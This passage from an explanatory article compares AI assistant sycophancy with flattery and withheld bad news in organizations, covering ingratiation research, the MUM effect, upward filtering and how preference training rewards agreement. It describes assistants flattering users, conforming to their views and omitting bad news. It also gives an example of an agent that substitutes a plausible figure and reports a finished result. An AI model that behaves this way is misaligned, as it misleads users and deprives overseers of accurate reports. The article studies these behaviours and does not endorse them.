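# AI Assistant Sycophancy Compared with Flattery and Suppressed Bad News in Organizations

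## What are sycophancy, ingratiation and suppressed bad news?

Sycophancy in an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the tendency to fit an answer to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Employees do something similar when they flatter their superiors, agree with them too readily or keep bad news from them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied these habits since the 1960s, mostly under the names ingratiation and employee silence. Research on AI sycophancy is much newer. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on it in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and the oldest dated from 2023.

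Suppose a manager plans to open a second warehouse in March. The plan assumes that a supplier will deliver the shelving in six weeks, although the supplier's last three deliveries each took twelve. The manager shows the plan to a subordinate who handles those deliveries and asks for her opinion. She might praise the manager's vision, say that March looks realistic when she doesn't think so, or give useful advice about floor space without mentioning the deliveries.

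The manager then pastes the same plan into an AI assistant, along with the delivery records. The assistant could go wrong in the same ways. It could compliment the plan, endorse the March date, or write several useful paragraphs about floor space without mentioning the supplier.

Praise for the manager is flattery. Endorsing the date is opinion conformity, which means expressing more agreement with someone than one's own evidence or view supports. Leaving out the deliveries is withheld bad news. A single reply can contain all three. The manager can discount praise and ask for the reasons behind an agreement, but will find it much harder to ask about a late supplier that nobody has mentioned.

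### Ingratiation and employee silence

The usual definition of ingratiation comes from the social psychologist Edward E. Jones, who published a book on the subject in 1964. *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983) quotes it as covering strategic behaviours "illicitly designed" to influence how attractive a particular person finds one's qualities. Jones included other-enhancement (flattery), opinion conformity and self-presentation. The subordinate's praise is other-enhancement, and her agreement about March is opinion conformity. If she mentioned how well she ran the last office move, that would be self-presentation. In the workplace, the target is typically someone with more power, such as a boss who decides on pay.

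The definition needs the word "illicitly" because nearly everyone wants to be liked. Jones also offered a looser definition, behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target", but recognised that it was too broad. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, explains that ingratiation goes beyond what people normally expect of each other when they try to get along. The ingratiator seems to be keeping the conversation pleasant but is really after a later benefit.

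This makes ingratiation depend on motive, which is hard to measure. In Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car, and otherwise it is just help. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, and according to Tulips, Jones thought that people can convince themselves much of the time that they are not doing it. If so, conscious intent is a poor test of ingratiation even in people, and researchers need something they can observe. So even if a program has no motives and therefore cannot ingratiate, that is a weak objection to comparing assistants with employees.

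*International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) defines employee silence as withholding work-related ideas, questions or concerns from someone who could bring about change. It measures silence that stems from fear, resignation, concern for others or selfishness. Employees can therefore stay silent without trying to please anyone, for example because they have given up on being heard.

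The corresponding term for speaking up is voice, which Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, uses for volunteering suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organization. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, argue that voice and silence are not opposites. The warehouse case supports this, since the subordinate who offers ideas about floor space is exercising voice while staying silent about the supplier. A colleague who has never seen the delivery records is not silent in this sense, because she has nothing to withhold.

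Employees stay silent partly because people in general are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news to the person it concerns, which psychologists call the MUM effect. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, conclude from earlier research that hierarchy appears to intensify this reluctance. A man at a non-profit told them, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". If people at several levels each leave out or soften bad news before reporting to the next, less of it reaches each level. This is called upward filtering, and it may give the person at the top a false picture even though nobody told an outright lie.

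### Assistants and agents

An AI assistant is a chat interface to a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further to be useful in conversation. This later stage usually includes preference training, which moves the model towards answers that human raters or users prefer. The model bases each reply on the user's message, the conversation so far, standing instructions from the developer (the "system prompt") and, in some products, stored notes about the user. Anything in that text can affect the reply, so a user who mentions being proud of a plan may get a different answer than one who presents the same plan without saying so.

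An AI agent is the same kind of model with tools attached. Software around the model carries out the actions it selects, such as opening files or running code, returns the results as text, and repeats this until the model ends the task. The manager could ask an agent to work out an opening date from the delivery records. That might take hundreds of steps, but the manager sees only a short final report. Suppose the agent cannot open the records, substitutes a plausible delivery time and reports a finished estimate. This is agentic upward deception, in which the final report implies success although the record of actions shows failure or substitution. The bad news now concerns the agent's own work rather than the manager's plan, so the nearest human parallel is an employee who covers up a missed step. The agent's case is easier to study because researchers can check the report against the agent's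 actions if the software keeps a full log.

### What counts as sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects dictionary entries that describe sycophancy in everyday English as servile or insincere praise of powerful people, usually for the flatterer's own gain. AI researchers mostly use the word for the behaviour, regardless of motive. Their early tests checked whether a model sided with a user who was wrong about a question with a known answer. Later work added social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image even where no fact is in dispute. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who introduced that idea, counted behaviours such as validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting a doubtful framing of the problem.

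As a result, "sycophancy" has several meanings. Ye and colleagues sorted the behaviours in their set of 70 papers by whether a reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or indirectly. They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

| Behaviour | Papers covering it | Mean expert rating |
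|---|---|---|
| Openly siding with the user's position | 44 on facts, 30 on opinions | 1.13 |
| Indirectly favouring the user's position, for example through selective evidence | 11 on facts, 16 on opinions | 1.20 |
| Openly praising or validating the user | 12 on traits, 11 on emotions | 1.15 |
| Indirectly deferring to or comforting the user, for example by omitting painful feedback | 1 on traits, 5 on emotions | 0.14 |

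Some papers count in more than one row. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they did not agree on what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 would mean that any one expert's ratings could stand in for the rest.

The bottom row complicates the comparison with employees. Omitting feedback to spare someone's feelings is about the closest a chat assistant comes to the MUM effect, yet few AI researchers have studied it, and the experts hardly counted the behaviours in that row, as a group, as sycophancy. Leaving out evidence against the user's opinion belongs two rows higher, among behaviours the experts clearly considered sycophantic. The missing paragraph about the supplier could belong in either row, depending on whether one thinks the omission protects the March date or the manager's pride.

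Disagreement over the term also produces contradictory results. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, or standard tests, that include Google's Gemini. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a factual answer, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues built to measure social sycophancy, ranks it the least sycophantic. Both rankings may well be right, so a claim that assistants are more or less sycophantic than people means little unless the behaviour is specified.

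Some evidence supports these distinctions. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read and rate chatbot conversations, and the ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The first two look a lot like opinion conformity and flattery. None of the eight questions in the finished scale is about what the chatbot left out, which someone reading a transcript often couldn't know.

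### Measuring the gap

A measure that works for both people and machines can't depend on motives. The best candidate is the difference between the view a speaker would give independently and the view the same speaker gives to the person to be pleased. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from Jones's theory and applies it to seven models.

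Li and colleagues' main test used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers first gave each model a post as a story about an unnamed narrator, asked for an evaluation in five different wordings and took the majority verdict. They then gave the model the same post as if the user had written it, with no further instruction. In one post, a former juror describes recognising the defendant as a bully from college, keeping quiet about it and pushing for a conviction. When asked about "the narrator", a model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. It told the "user" that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

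Across the seven models, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical verdicts disappeared when the model addressed the user directly. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer. Li and colleagues counted only changes of stance, so a kind reply that still found the user at fault did not count as sycophantic. In a second test, on unpopular opinions, models often switched to taking no stance. The researchers call this evasive sycophancy and observe that ingratiation theory does not clearly predict it. It probably resembles the behavior that theorists of employee silence describe.

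Some of the gap may reflect a difference in the prompts rather than sycophancy, because the independent condition asked for an evaluation and the user-facing condition did not, although posts on that forum do generally invite a verdict. The independent judgments are not necessarily correct either. Claude found the narrator at fault in 94% of posts and the small model Qwen 2.5 in 58%, so they cannot both be well calibrated. The gap measures how much softer a model's judgments are when it responds to the user, and this inconsistency is relevant to a comparison with human flatterers.

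Researchers usually have to ask employees what they held back. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 34 (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. This figure can't be used to conclude that people are worse than models, because it is the share of people who said they had ever had the experience in their jobs, while Li and colleagues report the share of critical verdicts lost in single exchanges.

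### What a fair comparison holds constant

Drawing on communication research, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human and AI sycophancy are comparable but distinct. Both involve excessive agreement and suppressed dissent, and both appeal to the recipient's wish to think well of themselves. But they arise differently. A human sycophant acts within a known hierarchy, pursues goals, may create opportunities to give praise, and often has an audience that can recognize the flattery. An assistant has no career to advance, mostly reacts to what the user has said, and usually does so in private.

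Du and colleagues seem broadly right, but they overstate the absence of hierarchy, since they also describe the assistant as a service provider from which users expect deference. Their description of the system as merely reactive also fits chat better than agents, which report on their own work whether or not the user has expressed a view. Their argument is still useful for working out what has to match between assistants and organizations before a difference in rates is meaningful.

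When a model is compared with a human speaker, the person to be pleased should have a similar relationship to both. Many studies judge a model against a human baseline, meaning how often people do the same thing in the same situation. Cheng and colleagues compared models with people answering on Reddit, who are strangers to the poster and have little to gain from being nice. A model that is gentler than these strangers is not necessarily gentler than a subordinate talking to a boss. Li and colleagues add that models and people may differ in their moral views, in which case a difference in verdicts is not evidence of flattery.

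Both speakers also need the same information. An assistant that overlooks the late deliveries has made a mistake, and only one that can identify the problem when asked neutrally has withheld anything. A complication is that the listener's opinion is itself information. If the manager is confident about March, perhaps the manager knows something, and a sensible adviser would move a little towards that view. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate this from sycophancy by asking a model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The extra movement that comes from the user being the source is

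log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

where each p is the probability that the model states in that condition. For GPT-4o mini the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.398, but 0.323 of it already appeared when the opinion came from a third party, leaving 0.075 for the user. A researcher who counted the whole shift as sycophancy would have overstated it about fivefold. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B the user's share was 0.624, enough to move an estimate of 50% to about 65%, and a third party's opinion had almost no effect. The method is not perfect, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that quoting only one outside opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

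Stakes are the hardest thing to match. The subordinate may be risking a promotion, while the assistant, whose habits come from training, risks nothing comparable. Researchers can still vary the pressure on each side and measure how the gap changes. When Li and colleagues told models that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of critical verdicts that disappeared rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average. A human study would need a similar comparison, such as between what employees tell a boss who controls their pay and what they tell one who does not.

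How researchers can measure sycophancy also depends on whether a correct answer exists. If delivery records can show that six weeks is optimistic, researchers can count errors. No record can show whether the plan is bold or reckless, so there they need to measure the gap or use a standard of consistency. Atwell and colleagues, for example, compare a model's stated probability with the one that Bayes' rule would derive from its other estimates. They found that pressure from the user's opinion sometimes reduced a model's error by this standard, because the model had been too slow to respond to evidence. Although sycophancy and inaccuracy usually occur together, researchers therefore can't use one to measure the other.

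The ideal experiment would give employees and assistants the same flawed plan and the same records, collect an independent assessment from each, and then have each respond to the plan's author. Neither Li and colleagues nor Atwell and colleagues tested people in this way, and Milliken and colleagues had only their interviewees' recollections. Comparisons between the two literatures are therefore mostly indirect. They have to consider flattery, agreement and withheld bad news separately, and for each one examine how common it is among assistants and subordinates, how much it damages users' and superiors' decisions, and how far developers or managers can correct it.

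## Why do subordinates flatter superiors and hold back bad news?

The subordinate who handles the shelving deliveries presumably wants the warehouse to open on schedule, but she may still praise the plan and keep quiet about the supplier. One reason is that superiors reward people who please them. But people also put off giving bad news to strangers who can do nothing for them, and many employees have concluded that speaking up at work is dangerous or pointless. A company can change how it rewards people, but that would do little for someone who simply dreads upsetting the manager.

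### Rewards for flattery

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the results of 69 studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on how well the flatterer was liked. The size of the effect varied with the tactic and how transparent it was. It also varied with whether the flatterer was addressing a superior, a peer or a subordinate, and whether the person judging had received the flattery or only watched it.

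*Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes* (Higgins, Judge and Ferris, 2003) found that ingratiation correlated with ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in workplaces, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57% of employees who ingratiate more than the median get an above-median rating, compared with 43% of those who ingratiate less. That is a modest advantage in any one appraisal, though it could add up over a career. Many of the outcome measures combined ratings with pay and promotion, so the figures don't isolate the effect on careers.

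The workplace figure is also harder to interpret. Employees who do good work may get on better with their bosses and compliment them more, so the flattery may result from good ratings instead of causing them. Laboratory experimenters can rule this out by deciding who flatters whom, but they usually study strangers who meet once. Together, the two kinds of study make it likely that flattery helps a little.

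A subordinate has the most to gain from flattering the person who decides her pay, but that also gives this person reason to suspect her praise. Agreeing with the March date is probably safer than praising the manager's vision, because agreement can pass for a professional judgment. Saying nothing about the supplier is safer still, because she makes no statement that could seem insincere.

### Why agreement pays even if the boss dislikes flattery

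A superior who sees through compliments may still end up rewarding agreement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this happens when firms rely on subjective performance evaluation. In his model, workers conform because of the firm's efforts to make them work hard, not because they like pleasing people.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number and asks an employee to investigate. The harder the employee works, the more accurate her estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate, and nobody will ever learn the true figure, so the boss can only judge the employee's work by how close the two estimates are. This rewards effort, because a more accurate estimate tends to be closer to the boss's. But the employee can also get closer by finding out what the boss thinks and adjusting her estimate to match, which doesn't help the boss learn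 the number.

An illustrative example, with numbers that are not Prendergast's, shows what the boss loses. Suppose the manager and the subordinate each estimate how many orders a day the new warehouse will receive. Her evidence says 100 and the manager's says 120. She has also picked up a hint, perhaps from a remark over lunch, that the manager has 120 in mind. Her evidence, the manager's evidence and the hint each contain an independent error with a variance of 4, and neither person had any expectation about the number beforehand. (With errors this small a gap of 20 would be a freak result, but the weights below depend only on the three variances being equal.)

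Her pay depends on matching the manager, so she needs the best guess of the manager's figure. Her own evidence suggests 100, with a variance of 8, because both her error and the manager's separate the two estimates. The hint suggests 120, with a variance of 4. The standard way to combine them is to weight each by one divided by its variance:

(100/8 + 120/4) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 113.3

She reports 113.3. The manager averages that with 120 and plans for 116.7 orders. An honest report of 100 would have led the manager to plan for 110. How much she distorts the plan depends on how well she knows what the manager thinks.

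| What she knows of the manager's estimate | Her report | Manager's combined estimate | Variance of its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 110 | 2 |
| A hint with variance 4 | 113.3 | 116.7 | 3.33 |
| The exact figure | 120 | 120 | 4 |

The last row is no better than the manager's own estimate, so the company gains nothing by asking her. In the middle row, she contributes only a third as much as she would by being honest.

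Suppose the manager knows exactly how the subordinate arrives at her report. Tripling the report and subtracting twice the manager's own figure recovers her evidence, but it also adds twice the error in her hint, which the manager doesn't know. The recovered figure therefore has a variance of 4 + (2² × 4) = 20. The best estimate gives it one sixth of the weight and the manager's own estimate five sixths, which comes to 116.7 again. Knowing her method doesn't change the estimate here, but it does give the manager a more realistic idea of how wrong the estimate might be. A manager who took the report for independent confirmation would think the variance was 2.

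The obvious remedy is to stop paying her for closeness to the manager's view. On a fixed salary she has no reason to guess what the manager thinks, but she also has less reason to investigate. In the example, an honest report based on less work is still worth at least as much as a thorough one biased towards the manager's view, provided the variance of her evidence is no more than 20, five times what it was. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to avoid incentive contracts altogether to keep its workers honest. He also concludes that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralized, presumably because there is less to gain from involving people who repeat what their superiors already think.

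Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, work out the same trade-off for a manager who likes people with similar opinions and inflates their evaluations. The manager states an opinion, and the worker then chooses both how hard to work and what opinion to report. The best report lies between the two real opinions:

reported opinion = [k × manager's opinion + (1 + c) × worker's opinion] / (k + 1 + c)

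Here c is the cost of the worker's effort, and k is the square of the weight of the manager's evaluation in the worker's pay, divided by the penalty the firm imposes on managers for apparent bias. If k and c are both 1, the worker moves a third of the way towards the manager. Halving the weight of the evaluation cuts k to 0.25, and the worker, at the same level of effort, moves only a ninth of the way. But a smaller weight also gives the worker less reason to make an effort.

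In their model, the firm also has its own observation of the worker's performance, and paying more for that raises effort without increasing k. A company with a good independent measure could therefore reward work without also rewarding agreement, but many companies lack one. Prendergast and Topel (1993) point out in *Favoritism in Organizations* that evaluations are typically a supervisor's impressions rather than easily quantifiable measures of output. They argue that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, following bureaucratic rules and attaching wages to jobs. They also warn that checking on supervisors directly can create yes-men too, because a supervisor whose evaluations have to match head office's expectations will learn what those expectations are.

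Evidence that companies behave like this is thinner than the theory. *More on Subjective Executive Appraisal* (1972), a case study of executives, tested whether people win promotion by resembling their superiors. Subordinates who were moving up did not necessarily share their superiors' backgrounds or attitudes, but they were significantly more aware of their superiors' views than those not being considered for promotion. This is what one would expect if knowing a superior's views helps people win promotion, but also if attentive people are better at their jobs or if executives confide in their favourites.

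Overcoming Bias also objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the last possible moment and stop employees from comparing notes, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear and let subordinates talk to each other. The post suggests that these bosses want to signal dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. This is a fair criticism of the model as an account of bosses, but the subordinate still has an incentive to agree. A boss who announces the answer creates the situation in the bottom row of the table, where the subordinate can earn full marks without doing any work.

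### The reluctance to give bad news

None of this explains why people hesitate to give bad news to someone who has no power over them. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment on this by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. Each of 36 participants was working on a dummy task when an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for good or bad news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the task was comparing deodorants and the absent man's name was Glenn Lester. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him, and an actor playing Lester walked in.

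All but one of the participants told Lester that he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good. When the news was bad, only 26% told him it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The participants had not caused the news and had no role that tied them to Lester. The gap is very large, though the sample was small.

Tesser, Rosen and a colleague followed this up in 1972 in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. The call came while both were out, and then one of them returned. When it was the other actor, 85% of the participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. When it was the actor expecting the news, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. So people are willing to discuss bad news, but often not with the person it concerns. In a company, this could mean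 that everyone in the subordinate's department has heard about the late deliveries except the manager who needs to know.

Researchers still disagree about why people hold back bad news. Head and colleagues list six possibilities from a 1975 review by Tesser and Rosen. People may feel guilty, fear that the recipient will think badly of them, dislike having to act solemn, not want to spoil the recipient's mood, prefer to say what the recipient wants to hear, or be unsure whether it is their place to tell. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, reduces the dispute to whether messengers are worried about themselves or the recipient, and whether their reluctance is a private discomfort or a display for others.

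The best evidence that reluctance to give bad news is a display for others comes from a 1980s experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, summarized by The Decision Lab. Participants had to give an actor the results of a test. Those who believed the test-taker could see them were much slower to deliver a bad result than a good one, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally fast. Private discomfort should have slowed both groups, so Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate to avoid making a bad impression. Messengers have reason to worry about this, since *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) reports research finding that people think badly of those who bring bad news, even when the messenger is innocent.

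Dibble found the opposite pattern when he asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend, who needed to pass to graduate on time, then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to share the result was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email, although a wish to keep up appearances should have mattered most face to face. Fear of distressing the friend strongly predicted reluctance, with a standardized coefficient of 0.79. The coefficient for fear of blame was 0.12, and fear of a negative evaluation did not significantly predict reluctance.

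These students were describing what they would feel, and people asked about their motives may prefer to give a kind one, as Bond and Anderson had already suspected. A friend who failed an exam also has little reason to blame the person who saw the mark. Dibble suggests that the closeness of the friendship might explain the difference from earlier research, but his own dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), is some evidence against this. It reports an experiment with 165 people in which one person told another a test score face to face. The people giving the score took longer to begin when it was low, and whether the recipient was a close friend or a stranger made no significant difference.

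Neither fear of blame nor a wish to look considerate easily explains the results of an older field experiment. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people returned more good-news cards than bad-news cards in every city except Madrid. Someone who finds a postcard can leave it on the seat without anyone knowing. Most likely, several motives operate, and their mix depends on who is watching and what the messenger risks.

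The same gap would appear if people didn't particularly dislike sharing bad news but were eager to share good news. In another experiment from the dissertation, 114 participants had to pass on a high, medium or low score. Both their delay and their reluctance rose steadily as the score fell, so eagerness to share good news and reluctance to share bad news probably both contribute. If so, a manager would hear about successes unusually fast and about problems late.

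Eagerness to pass on good news connects the MUM effect with flattery, because bringing the boss good news can be a way to please them, much like a compliment. In *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News*, 275 students read a scenario in which they either depended on the recipient for something they wanted or did not. They were more likely to pass on good news than bad, and the difference varied with their dependence. The researchers also measured how much gratitude and liking the students expected to earn, and treated the answers as signs of ingratiation.

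However, a clear duty to deliver the news may change people's behaviour. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell their subordinates whether budget requests had been approved. The researchers expected them to use memos when the answer was no, but they delivered bad news face to face significantly more often than by memo or telephone. The students were playing a role and passing news down the hierarchy, so the study doesn't show how they would have treated a boss. But they had explicit instructions to pass the news on, which the participants in Rosen and Tesser's deodorant experiment did not. The warehouse subordinate is closer to Rosen and Tesser's participants, because the manager asked what she thought of the plan but nobody told her that reporting on the supplier was her job.

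### Danger and futility

A subordinate who could get over her discomfort might still decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk. Suppose, again only for illustration, that she values preventing the delay at 10 and would count a damaged relationship with the manager as a loss of 40. If she sees a 50% chance that the manager will act on her warning and a 10% chance that the manager will resent it, the expected benefit is 5 and the expected loss is 4, so she speaks. If the chance of resentment rises to 20%, the expected loss is 8, so she stays quiet. She also stays quiet if the chance of resentment remains at 10% but the chance that the manager will act falls to 30%, because the expected benefit is then only 3.

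Subordinates may therefore keep quiet because they fear punishment or because they think speaking up is futile, and a manager who promises not to punish anyone has addressed only the fear. A subordinate who reports an accurate opening date also has to face an annoyed boss alone, while most of the benefit goes to the company.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, tried to explain how employees throughout a company can come to believe that raising problems is not worth the effort and may be dangerous. Their account begins with senior managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that dissent is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give employees few ways to comment on them. Employees talk to each other about what they see and come to share this belief. The argument was theoretical,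 and the paper didn't test it, but it explains why people who speak freely elsewhere may go quiet after joining such a company, which individual timidity can't explain.

Employees can also stay silent under a boss who has done nothing to discourage them from speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted and rarely check against their actual boss. Employees assume that a superior will take criticism of a project personally, that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other known influences.

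All of them could apply to the late shelving. The manager wrote the plan, the subordinate has no alternative supplier to offer, and the only meeting about it may include the manager's own boss. None of these is an absurd reason to hesitate, but someone who always keeps quiet never finds out whether this manager would have minded, so a mistaken belief could go uncorrected for years.

### How the losses add up

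So far there has been only one subordinate and one manager. In a large company the news about the supplier might pass from a warehouse clerk to a supervisor and then through several managers before reaching the person who can change the date. If each of five layers passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, the share that arrives is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If each of five layers passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only about a third reaches the top, although everyone in the chain is fairly candid. The losses compound because nobody further up can pass on what someone lower down left out. At 90% per layer, 59% would arrive, and with only two layers at 80%, 64% would.

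Some information has to be left out on its way up, since a chief executive can't read every delivery record. But the executive gets a distorted picture if subordinates pass on more of the good news than the bad. Suppose ten good and ten bad reports start at the bottom, and each of five layers passes on 95% of the good and 80% of the bad. On average, 7.7 good and 3.3 bad reports reach the top. Bad news has fallen from half of the total to 30%, and the executive may conclude that things are going well.

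The 33% figure assumes that every item runs the same independent risk of being withheld at each layer, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose instead that four fifths of bad news is routine and everyone passes it on, while the remaining fifth is so embarrassing that nobody does. The first managers to handle the news still pass on 80% of it, but all of that reaches the top. Real companies probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The higher figure is only partly reassuring, because the missing fifth is the news that people most wanted to hide. The calculation also ignores other routes. If the same news travels up two separate chains of five layers, the chance that at least one delivers it rises from 33% to 55%.

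Field studies confirm that people distort what they tell their superiors. Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, asked 52 managers and their immediate superiors how much difficulty various problems caused the manager, and used each pair's agreement to measure how accurately the manager had communicated. Managers who were keener on promotion communicated less accurately, though the relationship was weaker among those who trusted their superior. This fits the idea that people hide problems from whoever controls their careers. But a pair would also score badly on this measure if the manager had been frank and the superior hadn't listened.

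Researchers have found motives besides ambition in field studies. Athanassiades (1972), in *Communication Distortion*, reported that how much police subordinates distorted what they told superiors was related to how secure they felt. In a broader study the following year, Athanassiades treated distortion as a way for subordinates to pursue their own needs. On that view, both ambitious and anxious employees may distort their reports, and a company that removed the prospect of promotion would still have to deal with the anxiety.

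A later survey examined the superior's part in distorted communication. According to The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani questioned over 300 clerical and managerial employees of a large public utility in 1986 about four kinds of distortion: passing on only some of the information they received, summarizing it selectively, withholding something useful and actively changing it. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive reported distorting information less, especially by passing on only some of it. Those who were unsure what their role required reported distorting it more. The employees were anonymous but were describing their own conduct, so the survey is better evidence of which conditions accompany distortion than of how much distortion occurred.

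The 80% in the calculation is a guess, because none of these studies followed individual pieces of bad news through five layers and counted how many arrived. Read's pairs covered a single step, and the survey respondents reported their habits. The field evidence that bad news gets lost on its way up is much stronger than the evidence for how much gets lost.

People at the top may be poorly placed to estimate how much their subordinates hold back. Tourish and Robson (2003), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, found that informal upward feedback was mostly absent and, where it existed, inaccurately positive. The senior managers discouraged criticism, overestimated how much feedback they received, and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted.

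## Why do AI assistants flatter and agree, and what went wrong with GPT-4o?

AI assistants have no salary, promotion or manager to worry about, so most of the reasons subordinates flatter and agree don't apply to them directly. The usual explanation is that people rewarded agreement during training. This explains a good deal, including much of what went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But models defer to claims in their prompts even before they are trained on human ratings, and some of that deference is sensible.

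### How preference training produces agreement

Preference training usually starts with a model that the developer has already taught to hold a conversation by training it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training requires far more answers than people can read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

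The most widely used reward models assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and the larger the gap, the more reliably the better-scoring answer wins.

Suppose raters compare two equally good reviews of the warehouse plan, one endorsing the March date and the other questioning it. If raters choose the agreeing review 60% of the time, the reward model has to score it higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

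The effect of this gap on the assistant depends on how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Developers normally subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this trade-off. When every agreeing answer has one reward and every other answer has another, it simplifies to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty)

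If the model agreed 30% of the time before this stage, its old odds were 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

| Penalty for departing from the original model | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

In this example, the raters chose the review that questioned the date in four comparisons out of ten. But agreeing always scores slightly higher, so training that strongly rewards a higher score produces a model that agrees 96% of the time, which the raters never asked for.

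A model that rarely agreed before training has some protection. If it endorsed the March date only 1% of the time, training with a penalty of 0.5 would raise that to about 2%, but training with a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 37%.

Raters who can't check an answer are in much the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model, who wants accurate estimates but ends up rewarding agreement because there is nothing better to judge them by.

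### Do raters really prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first detailed case that raters favor answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had used in training, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic the answers were. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best.

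No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 60% in the example above is probably too high. With 56%, the model would agree 41% of the time under a penalty of 0.5 and 83% under a penalty of 0.1, so a small bias in the ratings can still make it agree much more often. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, which the example leaves out by making the two reviews equally good. If raters reward being right more than agreeing, training will push the model towards correcting the user.

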